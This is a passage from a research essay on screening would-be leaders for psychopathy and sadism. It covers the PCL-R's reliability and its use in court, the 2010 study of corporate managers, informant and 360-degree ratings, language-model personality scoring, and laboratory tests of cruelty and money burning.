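Defenders of the checklist think critics exaggerate how much assessors disagree. *Reliability and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised in the Assessment of Risk* (Olver, Stockdale and colleagues, 2020) pooled 15 studies of assessors working outside research and found an average agreement of 0.70, with 0.83 in Canada and 0.65 in the United States. It also found that differences between assessors accounted for about 32% of the variation in scores in one set of cases, but only 20% among assessors with formal training. Hare, a co-author, receives royalties from sales of the PCL-R.

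Training helps less with factor 1. Blais, Forth and Hare (2017) studied 280 people who had attended Hare's own workshops. According to Edens, their ratings agreed poorly on items such as remorse, charm and empathy, and the study concluded that their scores fell short of the standard recommended for criminal cases. Someone screening leaders would care most about these items.

The person being assessed can also influence the result. Olver and colleagues cite a study by Gillard and Rogers (2015) in which jail detainees with moderate to high factor 1 scores were better than others at hiding antisocial behaviour and lowering their scores on several tests. Assessments based on files alone may therefore be more accurate than those that include an interview. People can also be coached for the interview. A 1998 manual for defence lawyers in California reprinted the PCL-R interview questions and advised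 lawyers to work out a client's likely score before letting an expert see the client. A politician could prepare in the same way, and would usually have a thinner file than a prisoner, with no prison reports to contradict what they said in the interview.

### Predicting violence, and the death-penalty dispute

People with higher scores commit more violence and reoffend more often, but the link is not strong. Guy and colleagues (2005) pooled studies of prisons and psychiatric institutions and found a correlation of 0.17 between scores and physical violence. Olver and colleagues translate this into a gap of nearly 3 points between the average scores of people who were violent in these institutions and people who were not. That gives an AUC of about 0.60, not far above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

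The link between checklist scores and crime after release is modest to moderate, and Edens reports that it comes mainly from the items on delinquency, poor self-control and broken release terms. A lack of remorse predicts much less. This makes the checklist less useful for screening leaders, since most have no such record and differ mainly on factor 1.

Olver and colleagues found the opposite pattern among 385 men in a maximum-security prison. Factor 1 predicted disciplinary reports, including reports of violence, while factor 2 did not. However, their analysis controlled for earlier violence and childhood conduct problems, which overlap heavily with factor 2, so it may have hidden some of factor 2's effect.

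US courts have used PCL-R scores to help decide whether to sentence people to death. In Texas, jurors must consider whether a murderer would be dangerous in the future. The alternative to execution is normally life in prison, so the relevant danger is violence in a high-security prison. In 2020, DeMatteo and 12 other forensic specialists stated that the PCL-R cannot predict such violence accurately enough, and that nobody should use it for this purpose in death-penalty cases.

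They were also concerned about the effect of the word "psychopath" on jurors. In an experiment by Edens and colleagues, 60% of mock jurors supported execution when the case description called the defendant psychopathic, against 38% when an otherwise identical description said that he had no mental disorder. In a survey of more than 400 potential jurors in Dallas, 20% said that the word first brought Charles Manson to mind, and 12% said Hitler. If a government published a candidate's score, many voters would probably make similar associations. In 2016, a federal judge excluded PCL-R evidence from a murderer's sentencing retrial, citing both unreliability and prejudice.

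Olver and colleagues replied that the statement had reviewed the research selectively. In their pooled analysis, the checklist predicted violence in institutions about as well as tools built for that purpose, and they noted that hired experts also disagree when they use those tools. DeMatteo and colleagues answered in *Death Is Different* (2020) that much of this new evidence was irrelevant to their statement. Hare, Olver and colleagues (2020), in *The PCL-R and Capital Sentencing*, objected that the statement's own evidence on expert agreement came from hearings on sex offenders, not from death-penalty trials, and called its conclusion debatable. Their complaint about consistency is fair, but it does not show that experts agree in death-penalty trials.

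Olver and colleagues defend the checklist, but like its critics, they oppose using any single tool to make a yes-or-no prediction about a person. They would use the PCL-R only as one part of a wider assessment. A rule that barred every candidate with a score of 30 or more would go against the advice of both the checklist's defenders and its critics.

### The 2010 study of managers

*Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) reports the best-known use of the checklist outside prison. Paul Babiak, a consultant, assessed 203 managers and professionals whom seven US companies had chosen for management training. He drew on his own meetings with them, conversations with their bosses, colleagues and staff, and personnel records. He had agreed with the companies not to tell anyone there exactly what he was studying, so the managers could not prepare for a psychopathy test, as people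 in an open screening programme could.

The average score was 3.6, and 80% of the managers scored between 0 and 3. But eight people (3.9%) scored 30 or more, and the highest score was 34. News reports such as Green Left's *Corporate managers have more psychopathic traits, says study* (2011) compared "nearly 4%" of managers with 0.2% of the general population. The first figure comes from the full checklist and the second from a shorter screening version with a different scale. When Babiak and colleagues converted the managers' scores to the shorter scale, 3%, or about six people, reached the equivalent cutoff. That is still far above 0.2%, although the average manager scored slightly lower than the average member of the public.

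The study cannot support a general estimate for business. The companies had selected the participants, and even in a random sample of this size, finding eight people would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 8%. Babiak reviewed some scores with Hare, but nobody else scored the managers independently. His overall impression of each person may also have influenced his scoring of every item, a risk that the PCL-R manual warns about.

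He left out two items that did not apply, on breaking release terms and on types of crime, and scaled up the scores on the other 18. A manager therefore needed about 27 of the remaining 36 points to reach 30. At most 16 of those 27 points can come from Factor 1, so each of the eight must have scored at least 11 on impulsiveness, antisocial conduct and sexual relationships. The invented minister would score only 20 after the same adjustment. So the study counted managers who resembled prison psychopaths and left out the controlled type.

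It gives even less support to the claim that psychopaths abound among chief executives. Scores had almost no correlation with rank (0.02). The sample included 21 chief executives, company presidents and heads of divisions. Nine people scored 25 or more. The paper gives the management posts of seven of them, and none of those seven was a chief executive or president.

In a smaller study, Günter Stahl and colleagues applied the PCL-R to six chief executives known for their part in enormous frauds, according to WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite*. All six scored above the population average but below the cutoff for psychopathy. They may have scored below it because they were not psychopaths, or because the checklist is poor at recognising psychopaths who run companies, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

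### Successful psychopaths and the people nobody diagnoses

Researchers use the term "successful psychopaths" for people who have many psychopathic traits but stay out of prison and may do well at work. Smith and Lilienfeld proposed in 2013 that psychopathy can be both helpful and harmful in business. On this view, the same person may be creative and persuasive but treat colleagues badly. *Problem personalities in the workplace* takes up this idea in developing a test for corporate use. *Implications of Psychopathy for the Workplace* (Smith, 2013) breaks psychopathy into components such as boldness to see which help and which harm.

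Babiak and colleagues found that managers with higher PCL-R scores got better ratings from the people around them for communication (a correlation of 0.33) and strategic thinking (0.30). They got much worse ratings as team players (−0.71), and their formal performance appraisals were worse too (−0.41). Colleagues had evidently noticed the problem, but the companies were just as likely to see these managers as having high potential, and promoted them or marked them out for promotion anyway. Later workplace instruments, including the B-Scan 360, which colleagues can fill in, leave out the items about criminal behavior.

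Althaus and Baumann argue that the most dangerous people avoid detection altogether. These people know how much they would lose if others saw through them, and they have the self-control and social skill to present a false character for years. Althaus and Baumann quote Kaja Perina's remark that most studies of psychopaths use inmates, which leaves researchers to guess about the ones who never get caught. If the most dangerous psychopaths do avoid detection, a checklist built and tested on prisoners has mostly captured the features of those who get caught.

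This argument is plausible but hard to test. A low score could belong to a harmless person or a very skilful deceiver, so somebody determined to find a psychopath could dismiss any low score. The managers' poor ratings as team players also suggest that manipulative people often fail to fool those who work with them every day, so former colleagues may have seen through someone who can deceive an interviewer for two hours.

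### Larsen's case against the diagnosis

Some critics object to the concept of psychopathy itself, not just to how assessors measure it. In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, who teaches philosophy and forensic science at the University of Toronto, argues that decades of research have failed to confirm the common claims about psychopaths. He writes that people with the diagnosis are not meaningfully more violent than other offenders and do not reliably lack empathy or impulse control. He wants courts to stop using the diagnosis because it biases their decisions.

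Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* describes a systematic review by Larsen and colleagues of experiments on empathy in people assessed with Hare's checklists. According to Cooperman (2026), in *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?*, Larsen thinks people with the diagnosis perform just like anyone else in such experiments. He adds that measures such as heart rate and skin conductance contradict the idea that these people's emotions are shallow, and he is equally sceptical of the brain-scan research.

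Olver and colleagues wrote before the book appeared, but their figures are relevant to its claim about violence. They found small to moderate links between PCL-R scores and violence in institutions, so high scorers are somewhat more violent than other inmates. Whether a correlation of 0.17 is "meaningful" depends on what it is used for. Olver and colleagues also explain why comparing offenders only with one another can hide a real effect. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but it predicts much less about who plays best among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, most prisoners have a history of antisocial conduct, so differences in psychopathy may predict less among them than in the whole population.

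The findings on empathy can be read another way. An experiment can show that someone can recognise fear or sadness, but a swindler needs that ability and may use it to choose victims. Cooperman points out that such people would know what their victims feel and still not care. She also doubts that many genuine psychopaths volunteer for experiments and answer candidly. But neither point explains the normal bodily reactions that Larsen describes.

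Larsen's argument weakens the psychopathy label more than it weakens the case for screening. Some people lie, exploit and humiliate others for years, whether or not they share a disorder. DeMatteo and colleagues criticize the PCL-R but accept that high scores are associated with rule-breaking in many settings. But if Larsen is right, a high total does not identify a distinct kind of person whose future conduct an assessor can predict from the diagnosis. Screeners would have to look for lying and cruelty directly, in what the person has done and what others have seen.

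## Reports from acquaintances and records of past conduct

Screeners can get direct evidence of lying and cruelty from people who have seen it. Former colleagues, friends and spouses have watched a candidate for years, often when the candidate was not being assessed. Psychologists call these people's ratings informant reports. References, court files and old complaints can add evidence about particular events.

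### Gathering and combining ratings

An informant usually fills in a questionnaire like those in self-report studies, with "I" changed to "he" or "she". In a 360-degree review, which many employers use, the boss, staff and peers of the person being assessed all rate them. An outside firm often collects the forms and shows the employer only group averages, so that nobody can tell who gave which rating. This protects raters poorly when a minister has only three close advisers, or when a written comment describes a meeting that two people attended.

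Rewording a questionnaire for informants can also make it unreliable. *Self- and informant-based comparison of Dark Triad scales in German adults* notes that researchers usually improvise the informant versions of dark triad scales, without evidence that these versions are valid. Rico-Bordera, Pineda and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the dark personality traits with observer reports*, list a study whose improvised Machiavellianism scale had an internal consistency of −0.04, which means that informants' answers to one statement had almost no relation to their answers to the others.

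Even with a good questionnaire, one informant is not enough. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, pooled research on 44,178 people and found that two informants' ratings of the same person typically correlate between 0.30 and 0.45. This figure is the reliability of a single rater. Averaging several raters raises it, just as repeating a noisy test does, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the gain:

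reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the reliability of a single rater. If r is 0.30, ten raters have a combined reliability of (10 × 0.30) / (1 + 9 × 0.30), or 3 / 3.7, which is 0.81. Five raters reach only 0.68. If r is 0.45, five raters are enough to pass 0.80.

The formula assumes that raters make independent mistakes. Ten colleagues who have all heard the same false rumour will agree closely, and their average will be reliable but wrong. The same is true if a charming candidate has fooled all ten.

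The choice of raters matters as well as the number. The table gives Connelly and Ones's correlations between one informant's ratings and the person's own. Of the traits in the table, agreeableness (warmth and consideration for others) is the closest to the opposite of malevolence.

| Informant | Agreeableness | Emotional stability | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family member | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
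| Friend | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Work colleague | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Stranger | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

Colleagues see a person every day but judge two of the three traits only a little better than strangers do. Closeness seems to matter more than hours spent together. Connelly and Ones also describe a 2003 study by Kurtz and Sherker of roommates who had not met before moving in together. After two weeks, the roommates' ratings of each other matched self-ratings about as well as colleagues' ratings do on most traits. By week 15, they matched about as well as those of friends or family, whether or not the roommates got on. A screener might therefore learn more from a candidate's former roommate than from a colleague of ten years.

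Because the person being screened may be lying, it is more useful to know whether informants' ratings predict what people do than whether they agree with the person's own view.

### How well acquaintances predict conduct

Connelly and Ones compared how well informants' ratings and self-ratings predict job performance. A single informant's rating of conscientiousness correlated 0.29 with performance, against 0.20 for a self-rating. For agreeableness, the figures were 0.17 and 0.11. Connelly and Ones left out cases where the same supervisor had rated both personality and performance, because one opinion would then have influenced both ratings. The figures for informants come from only seven samples with 1,190 people, so they are less certain than those for self-ratings.

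Colleagues' ratings might predict job performance better than self-ratings simply because colleagues know how someone behaves at work. *A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality* tested this explanation with 291 raters of 97 people. Ratings from acquaintances who knew the person only outside work also predicted performance better than self-ratings did. This is encouraging for screening, since a candidate has less influence over an old neighbour than over current staff.

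*Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis of 152 samples with 33,033 people, found that informants rated people about as favourably as people rated themselves. Informants' advantage in predicting performance is probably that they rank people more accurately, which is what correlations measure.

For dark traits, the best evidence concerns how closely informants' ratings agree with people's ratings of themselves. Rico-Bordera and colleagues pooled 24 studies and found correlations of 0.47 for psychopathy, 0.44 for narcissism and 0.41 for Machiavellianism. For psychopathy and Machiavellianism, agreement was higher when the two people knew each other better. These correlations are respectable for traits that people have reason to hide, but most participants were volunteers with no job at stake. Only one of the studies measured sadism, so there is no pooled figure for the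 trait most directly tied to cruelty.

### The B-Scan 360

The B-Scan 360 is a questionnaire designed to measure psychopathic traits at work. Employees use it to describe a boss, a colleague or a subordinate. In *B-Scan 360 Long Form*, Babiak and Mathieu (2025) tested the long version in two studies with online samples. This version covers 15 narrow traits in four groups similar to the facets of the PCL-R. Supervisors with high scores also got low ratings for agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, similar to the results of other psychopathy measures. Babiak and Mathieu call the questionnaire promising but say it needs more research.

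These results show that the questionnaire is internally consistent and gives results much like those of similar ones. They are weaker evidence that it identifies psychopathic managers, because dislike of a boss could produce the same correlations. The evidence would be stronger if employees who had never met, and who had worked for the same manager at different times, gave similar scores, or if high scorers were later more likely to lose their jobs for misconduct.

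Craig Neumann, who worked with Babiak on the 2010 study of managers, told the University of North Texas that research on the B-Scan 360 supports the idea that subordinates can credibly evaluate a manager's psychopathic traits. The high scorers' poor ratings as team players in the 2010 study seem to support it too. But Babiak and colleagues had used co-workers' accounts to score the checklist, so the checklist scores and the team-player ratings were not fully independent.

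### Friends, rivals and frightened staff

Informants can also fake their ratings. Walker and MacCann (2024), in *Faking good and bad on self-reports versus informant-reports of Dark Triad personality*, asked 834 psychology students to complete dark triad questionnaires about themselves or an imagined friend. Some answered honestly, while others answered as if the person they were rating wanted to get a desirable job or avoid an undesirable one. Students rating a friend lowered some dark scores by as much as 1.35 standard deviations to make the friend look good, and raised some by as much as 3.70 to make the friend look bad. The difference is probably because most people's honest scores are already low, which leaves less room to lower them. Since the friends were imaginary, the experiment shows how far informants can distort their ratings but not how often they do.

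A rival with a grudge could therefore have a large effect. One rating that is 3.70 standard deviations too high raises the average of five raters by 0.74, and the average of ten by 0.37. Using the median would limit the damage from a single rater, but not from several rivals acting together.

Ratings would also be less useful if the candidate picked the raters. Connelly and Ones suspect that people asked to name any friend as an informant think first of their closest friends. A candidate for high office could easily name ten allies, whose ratings would agree and so have high inter-rater reliability. A screener could avoid this by drawing names from old staff lists, including people who resigned and people the candidate dismissed.

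These weaknesses came up in the online discussion of Jamie Harris's 2024 proposal for hard-to-fake tests. Clare Diane Harris at first listed 360-degree reviews and references as too easy to manipulate, because a clever and charming person could win over the raters or threaten them. A commenter called Tao replied that people with malevolent traits often have trouble avoiding discovery and have to keep changing jobs or social circles. Reviews might at least catch those who cannot hide these traits.

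Clare Diane Harris agreed that she had been too harsh, but thought the usefulness of acquaintances' reports depended on the person's power. Staff will hold back if they believe their boss can work out who criticised them and punish them for it, and this effect is stronger when the boss is more powerful. A 360-degree review of a sitting president would be of very little use, while one of a junior candidate might be quite informative. For someone who is already powerful, a screener would do better to find people who knew them earlier and no longer depend on them.

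Clare Diane Harris was also concerned about the "fervent followers" of charming narcissists, whose praise can obscure complaints. Suppose that eight people rate how well a manager treats others, from 1 to 5. If four give a 1 and four give a 5, the average is 3, the same as for a dull manager whom all eight rate 3. A reviewer who looks only at averages would miss the difference. Harris would be more optimistic about reviews if the person being reviewed could not identify the critics and the people reading the results knew about this pattern.

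Informants may also notice troubling behaviour without recognising what it could mean. A writer employed by Spencer Greenberg describes how he spoke to four people who knew the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried well. Greenberg suggested that Bankman-Fried might have "deficient affective experience", meaning that some emotions are weak or missing. None of the four seemed to have considered this before, but all then thought it at least plausible. Their answers are poor evidence about Bankman-Fried because Greenberg supplied the idea. A neutral interviewer would ask what the person did, for example after a colleague made a serious mistake, and interpret the answers later.

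### References, lawsuits and complaints

In ordinary reference checks, the candidate usually picks the referees, and a former employer who fears a lawsuit may confirm only the job title and dates. Calling someone the candidate didn't name can be more useful, particularly if the caller asks about specific events. "Did she keep her promises to you about pay?" is harder to answer with vague praise than "Is she trustworthy?"

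Court files and contracts are useful because a candidate cannot easily alter them. The number of lawsuits means little, since almost anyone who runs a large company will have faced some, but repeated accusations of the same conduct are more informative. Suppose that three business partners who have never been in contact each accuse a founder, in different years, of signing an agreement and then secretly diverting the profits. A shared rumour or a single grudge could hardly explain all three accusations. The screener would still have to find out how the cases ended and whether comparable founders face similar claims.

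Complaints by former staff need the same care. One complaint may be false or come from a poor worker whom the manager was right to fire. If several people from different employers described the same threats, their complaints would be much harder to dismiss. But a clean record is weak evidence of good character. Victims may be too afraid to complain, and a company can pay them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Powerful people have more ways to keep their records clean, so records have some of the same bias as 360-degree reviews.

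Governments already use careful background checks for security clearances. Clare Diane Harris considers these checks difficult but not impossible to game. A skilled fraudster might get through, or someone might steal the identity of a person who already has clearance. The checks are also expensive and can miss warning signs, as happened with Edward Snowden according to one paper she cites. They can still turn up dishonesty, past conflicts and openly malevolent behaviour that a candidate would leave off a questionnaire.

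### Language models as judges of character

Interviewing a dozen former colleagues about every candidate takes a lot of time. Language models can read a person's writing or an interview transcript in seconds, and researchers have begun to test whether the models can infer personality from such text.

Some studies have found good agreement between language models' ratings of people and those people's self-reports. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models rate people on five broad personality traits, without special training for the task. The models used spontaneous streams of thought in one sample and daily video diaries in the other. Their ratings agreed with self-reports about as well as ratings by people who know the person usually do, or better. Averaging the models' ratings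 gave the closest agreement. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* reports a similar result for symptoms of mental disorder, with an average correlation of 0.42 between the models' ratings and self-reports.

Other studies are less encouraging. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) reports that every correlation between models' scores and self-reported traits was below 0.26, accounting for less than 7% of the differences between people. Extra training for the task did not raise the correlations above that level, and asking a model to reason step by step made little difference. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that customised models agreed better with self-reports and general models without such training did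 worst. The type of material may explain part of the disagreement, since a private diary probably reveals more than a formal interview.

Pieter Bronkhorst and Jurgen Becker ran the test closest to the selection of leaders. *Can an algorithm judge a future leader?* (Dolan, 2026) describes how they trained a system on about 33 million words from 15,411 applicants for leadership jobs, who had explained in writing how they would handle simulated business problems. In a new sample of 1,168 applicants, the system's scores correlated 0.63 with those of experienced human assessors. Bronkhorst works for an assessment firm. The system measures skills such as strategic thinking, at which a ruthless applicant may excel. The training answers date from 2012 to 2021, before applicants could use ChatGPT to write them.

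There is much less evidence for dark traits. *Validation of Two Short Personality Inventories Using Self-Descriptions in Natural Language* used an older statistical method to score the words people chose to describe themselves. The scores correlated 0.35 with self-reported psychopathy, 0.35 with narcissism and 0.19 with Machiavellianism. But people who can fake a questionnaire can also describe themselves in flattering words.

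Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity*, compared 114 Reddit users' scores on a dark-trait questionnaire with nearly 57,000 comments the users had written for other purposes. One of the questionnaire's scales, "successful psychopathy", comes close to the callous but self-controlled type that worries Althaus and Baumann. None of the dark traits significantly predicted how toxic a user's comments were or any other feature of the language. People who said they were often uncivil online did write more negatively, so the method could detect open hostility. With 114 users, the study may have missed a weak link between traits and language. It also tested word-based measures and formulas, so a modern language model might do better, but published evidence that such a model can reliably score dark traits is hard to find.

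Faces are an even less promising source. Connelly and Ones found that strangers who saw only a still image of someone agreed somewhat about how agreeable that person was, with a correlation of 0.23 between raters. But strangers' ratings of agreeableness, based on images and other brief impressions combined, correlated only 0.09 with people's ratings of themselves. People may agree on what a kind face looks like without being right about who is kind, and a program trained on their impressions would learn the same stereotype.

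Most studies of language models have a related problem, because they use self-reports as the standard of accuracy. A model that matched self-reports perfectly would describe narcissists as they describe themselves. Politicians are also harder to assess, because speechwriters and press officers write much of what appears under their names. A better test would give a model emails that managers wrote years ago and check whether its scores predicted which of them later bullied staff or committed fraud. Researchers would also need to check that the model did not give people worse scores for their dialect or for writing in a second language.

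## Laboratory tests of cruelty and exploitation, and covert integrity tests

Acquaintances can report only what they have seen. Researchers can test for cruelty and exploitation more directly by giving someone the chance to hurt or cheat another person and observing what they do. They usually design the test so that the harm brings little or no profit. A participant who chooses to do harm anyway is unlikely to be acting out of greed and may be doing it for enjoyment.

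For ethical reasons, the harms are mild or fake. *Our Vulnerable Dark Side* lists several common set-ups, in which participants decide how much hot sauce a stranger must eat, or how long the stranger must keep a hand in ice water or hold an uncomfortable pose.

### Killing bugs and blasting strangers

Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, asked 71 psychology students to choose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring ice water. Those who chose killing received a modified coffee grinder and three cups, each holding a live pill bug and labeled with a name (Muffin, Ike or Tootsie). They had to drop the bugs into the machine and force down the cover. The grinder made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

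About 27% of the students chose to kill, 27% chose to help, 34% chose the toilets and 13% chose the ice water. Each standard deviation of extra sadism, as measured by a questionnaire, multiplied the odds of choosing to kill by 2.1, after adjusting for the dark triad, sex and fear of bugs. If an average student had a 27% chance of choosing to kill, a student one standard deviation higher in sadism would have a chance of about 44%, so most students at that level would still pick another job. The link was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left sex and fear of bugs out of the analysis. Among students high in sadism, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure than those who did not, and this finding held with or without those two adjustments.

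Another 71 students played a reaction-time game against a fictitious opponent. Before each round, the player chose a noise level from 0 to 10, and the winner could blast the loser with noise for up to five seconds. The opponent always chose 0, so the player was never provoked. Of these students, 32 could deliver their blasts immediately. The other 39 had to count how often a particular letter appeared in paragraphs of nonsense text before each blast.

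When blasting was easy, the strength of the blasts correlated with sadism (0.57), psychopathy (0.62) and narcissism (0.39). When it took work, only sadism was clearly related to how often students did the work (0.40). Buckels and colleagues concluded that only sadists will go to some trouble to hurt an innocent person. The evidence that only sadists do this is weak, because the effect of sadism fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.08) once the analysis included all four dark traits. The reported statistics also imply that this analysis covered just 27 of the 39 students.

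Larger studies support the general link between sadism and aggression. *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* reports eight studies with 2,255 people, in which sadism predicted aggression against both innocent people and those who had provoked the participant. The link held after accounting for impulsivity and other dark traits.

In a closer follow-up, *Those who (enjoy to) hurt*, Lobbestael, Wolf and colleagues (2024) gave 120 people both a bug task and a noise task. Dolan (2025), in *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind*, reports that pleasure rose in only 11% of participants after the bug task and 20% after the noise task. People high in coldheartedness, the unemotional part of psychopathy, enjoyed grinding bugs more than others did but did not grind more of them. Psychopathy did not strongly predict noise blasting either. A screener who only counted bugs and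 blasts would have missed this difference in enjoyment. The screener would have to ask people how they felt, and they could lie about that as easily as on a questionnaire.

The number of people who choose cruelty also depends heavily on the alternatives. More than half of the students in the 2013 study took one of the two bug jobs when the other options were toilets and ice water. When people can decline, few take part. *People with a preference for staying up late show higher tendencies* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Chinese study in which 25 of 214 adults put at least one bug in the grinder. In a similar experiment with maggots, described in *People behave more sadistically when they're bored* (Young, 2022), 13 of 129 people did so while watching a film. Twelve of the 13 were watching 20 minutes of a waterfall, which the researchers chose because it was dull. The other group watched a documentary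 about the Alps.

*On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression* (Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues, 2020) reports the maggot experiment, along with online experiments in which participants could change a stranger's pay. When participants could either raise or cut the pay, boredom led only people high in sadism to cut more. When cutting was the only change they could make, boredom had this effect even on people at the bottom of the sadism scale.

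A screening test without a kind option will flag people who are merely bored, but including one can make the test measure the wish to look good instead. Buckels and colleagues left out pleasant options for this reason, expecting that nearly everyone would pick them.

Obedience also complicates these tests. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* describes how other researchers have used bug killing to measure willingness to follow an experimenter's orders. A candidate who grinds up three bugs may be cruel or just obedient. Either trait could be worrying in a military general, but they call for different responses.

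### Destroying other people's money

Economists have built similar tests with money. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, put 116 people into groups of four. The players first placed bets, and two members of each group received extra money because their surnames came first in the alphabet. Everyone could then pay to destroy, or "burn", the others' money, at a price of between 0.02 and 0.25 units for each unit destroyed.

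In the main results, 62.5% of players burned money, and the average player lost nearly half of their earnings. A test that flagged so many people would be useless for finding a rare trait. The players also had motives other than cruelty. They mostly targeted the richest members of the group, and players who had received no gift cared whether the others deserved their money.

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, designed a game to remove envy and unfairness as motives for harming a partner. Forty Dutch students worked in fixed, anonymous pairs, rating magazine advertisements for money, and both members of a pair could expect to earn the same. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of the partner's money, at no cost and for no gain. In the open version, the partner could see what the student had done. In the hidden version, chance also destroyed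 a random amount, so the partner usually could not tell whether the student or chance was responsible. Students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one.

Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the difference to a pleasure in being nasty that people indulge when nobody can blame them. They acknowledge that students may instead have destroyed money because they expected their partners to do the same.

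Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, tested that possibility with 300 students. Each player had 60 Czech crowns and could burn 30 of the partner's at no cost. The students made this choice in three situations: without knowing what the partner would do, with separate answers for a partner who had burned and one who had not, and with a richer partner who could do nothing. A spiteful person would burn every time. A reciprocal person would burn only in response to burning, and someone who dislikes inequality would also burn the richer partner's money.

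The reciprocal motive can be written as a short model. A player's kindness is what they leave the partner minus the average of what they could have left. Leaving 60 crowns counts as 60 − 45 = 15, and leaving 30 counts as −15. If a player thinks the partner will burn with probability p, the partner's expected kindness is 15 − 30p. Reciprocal players gain satisfaction equal to their own kindness times the partner's, multiplied by a positive number θ for how much they care about reciprocity. Burning is free, so it is the better choice when:

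θ × (−15) × (15 − 30p) > θ × 15 × (15 − 30p)

This holds only if p is above one half, so a person with no wish to hurt a peaceful partner will burn money if they think the partner is more likely than not to burn money too.

By these criteria, 45% of the students were reciprocal, another 45% never burned, 6% disliked inequality and only 1.7% (five people) were spiteful. About 26 students burned money in the ordinary version of the game, but only five of them were spiteful, so a screener who treated burning as a sign of malice would have been wrong about four times out of five. Even the "spiteful" label is broad, because it includes people who simply want to finish ahead. The five scored lower than the others on an empathy questionnaire, which suggests that the label reflects a real difference. Hiding the choice made no significant difference, although the experiment had a 93% chance of detecting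 an effect as large as the one an earlier study had found.

The obvious remedy is a one-sided game, in which the partner cannot strike back and the player has nothing to fear. Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, review such games and find that the share of players who destroy money ranges from zero to 15.5%. Their review also includes many experiments in which a small change in the situation had a large effect:

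| Change in the situation | Share who did harm before the change | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| The other player can also strike first | 4% | About 50% |
| People decide as part of a group | About 4% | About 13% |
| People must tell the experimenter what they chose | 29.8% | 15.8% |
| Players hug before the game | 22% | 0% |

Destruction is sometimes also a moral protest. In Japan, people gave up money to reduce donations to shops that had ignored a request to close during the COVID-19 pandemic. When they learned that a shop was taking safety precautions or was at risk of bankruptcy, the extra destruction disappeared.

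Links between personality and destruction in this game are inconsistent. Jeon and Mago cite one study in which people high in dark triad traits destroyed more, and another in which people more open to new experiences did. Two studies found more destruction among people with strong entrepreneurial tendencies, so a screener using the game in the technology industry might measure those tendencies instead of malevolence.

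### Exploitation and the dark factor

To study exploitation without cruelty, economists use games in which players can earn more by acting selfishly. In the dictator game, for example, one player receives some money and decides how much of it, if any, to give to a stranger who has no say.

When Moshagen and colleagues proposed the dark factor in 2018, they compared people's scores with other questionnaires and with selfish and dishonest behaviour in games. People with higher scores tended to behave worse. This supports the idea that the dark traits share a core, but it does not show that the games can test a person for that core. Many ordinary people keep most of the money in a dictator game, and someone might keep all of it because they are poor or think the experimenter invented the stranger who would receive the rest.

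### Why a good experiment can be a poor test

An experiment compares groups, while a screening test has to rank individuals. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2018) showed how these aims can conflict, and called the problem the reliability paradox. Reliability depends on how much people really differ from one another, compared with the amount of random error:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

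Suppose players' typical noise levels and random error each have a standard deviation of 2. The reliability is 4 / (4 + 4), or 0.5. If players were more alike, with a standard deviation of 1, the reliability would fall to 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, even though the random error was unchanged. A task on which everyone reacts alike is ideal for showing the effect of boredom or secrecy, because individual differences don't obscure it, but the lack of differences also makes the task bad at telling people apart.

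Hedge and colleagues measured how stable people's scores were on seven classic laboratory tasks, mostly of attention and self-control. Reliability ranged from 0 to 0.82 and was low for most tasks. The researchers did not study cruelty, so these figures do not apply directly to tests of it. But a single choice about whether to burn money or kill a bug gives even less information than the hundreds of responses people make in an attention task.

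Repeating these noisy measures could reduce the error, but many of the tasks work only once. After the experimenter explains that the bugs were safe and the opponent was a computer program, the candidate will not believe the cover story again.

Scoring is also inconsistent. Elson and colleagues (2014) found at least 13 ways of calculating an aggression score from the noise-blast game. When they applied different methods to data from three studies, the size and statistical significance of the effects varied greatly. The rules vary as well. Players in the 2013 study set the loudness and length of the blast over eight rounds, while *The Game Within the Game* describes a seven-round version with riddles, in which players choose only the length.

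In the 2013 study, psychopathy correlated at 0.62 with the overall strength of the blasts, but at only 0.22 with a score for how players reacted once they saw that the opponent was harmless. A psychopathic candidate might therefore pass or fail depending on which score the examiner chose. An examiner would have to fix the rules and the scoring in advance, and then test them on new people.

The most serious weakness of these tests is that the right answer is obvious. A candidate for prime minister who is asked to choose between killing bugs in a coffee grinder and cleaning a toilet will choose the toilet. Most participants in these studies were students with nothing at stake, and *Sadism and Personality Disorders* (Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer, 2023) describes research on sadism in general as dominated by questionnaires and convenience samples. As with questionnaires, callous people with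 good self-control would probably find these tests the easiest to pass.

### Covert integrity tests

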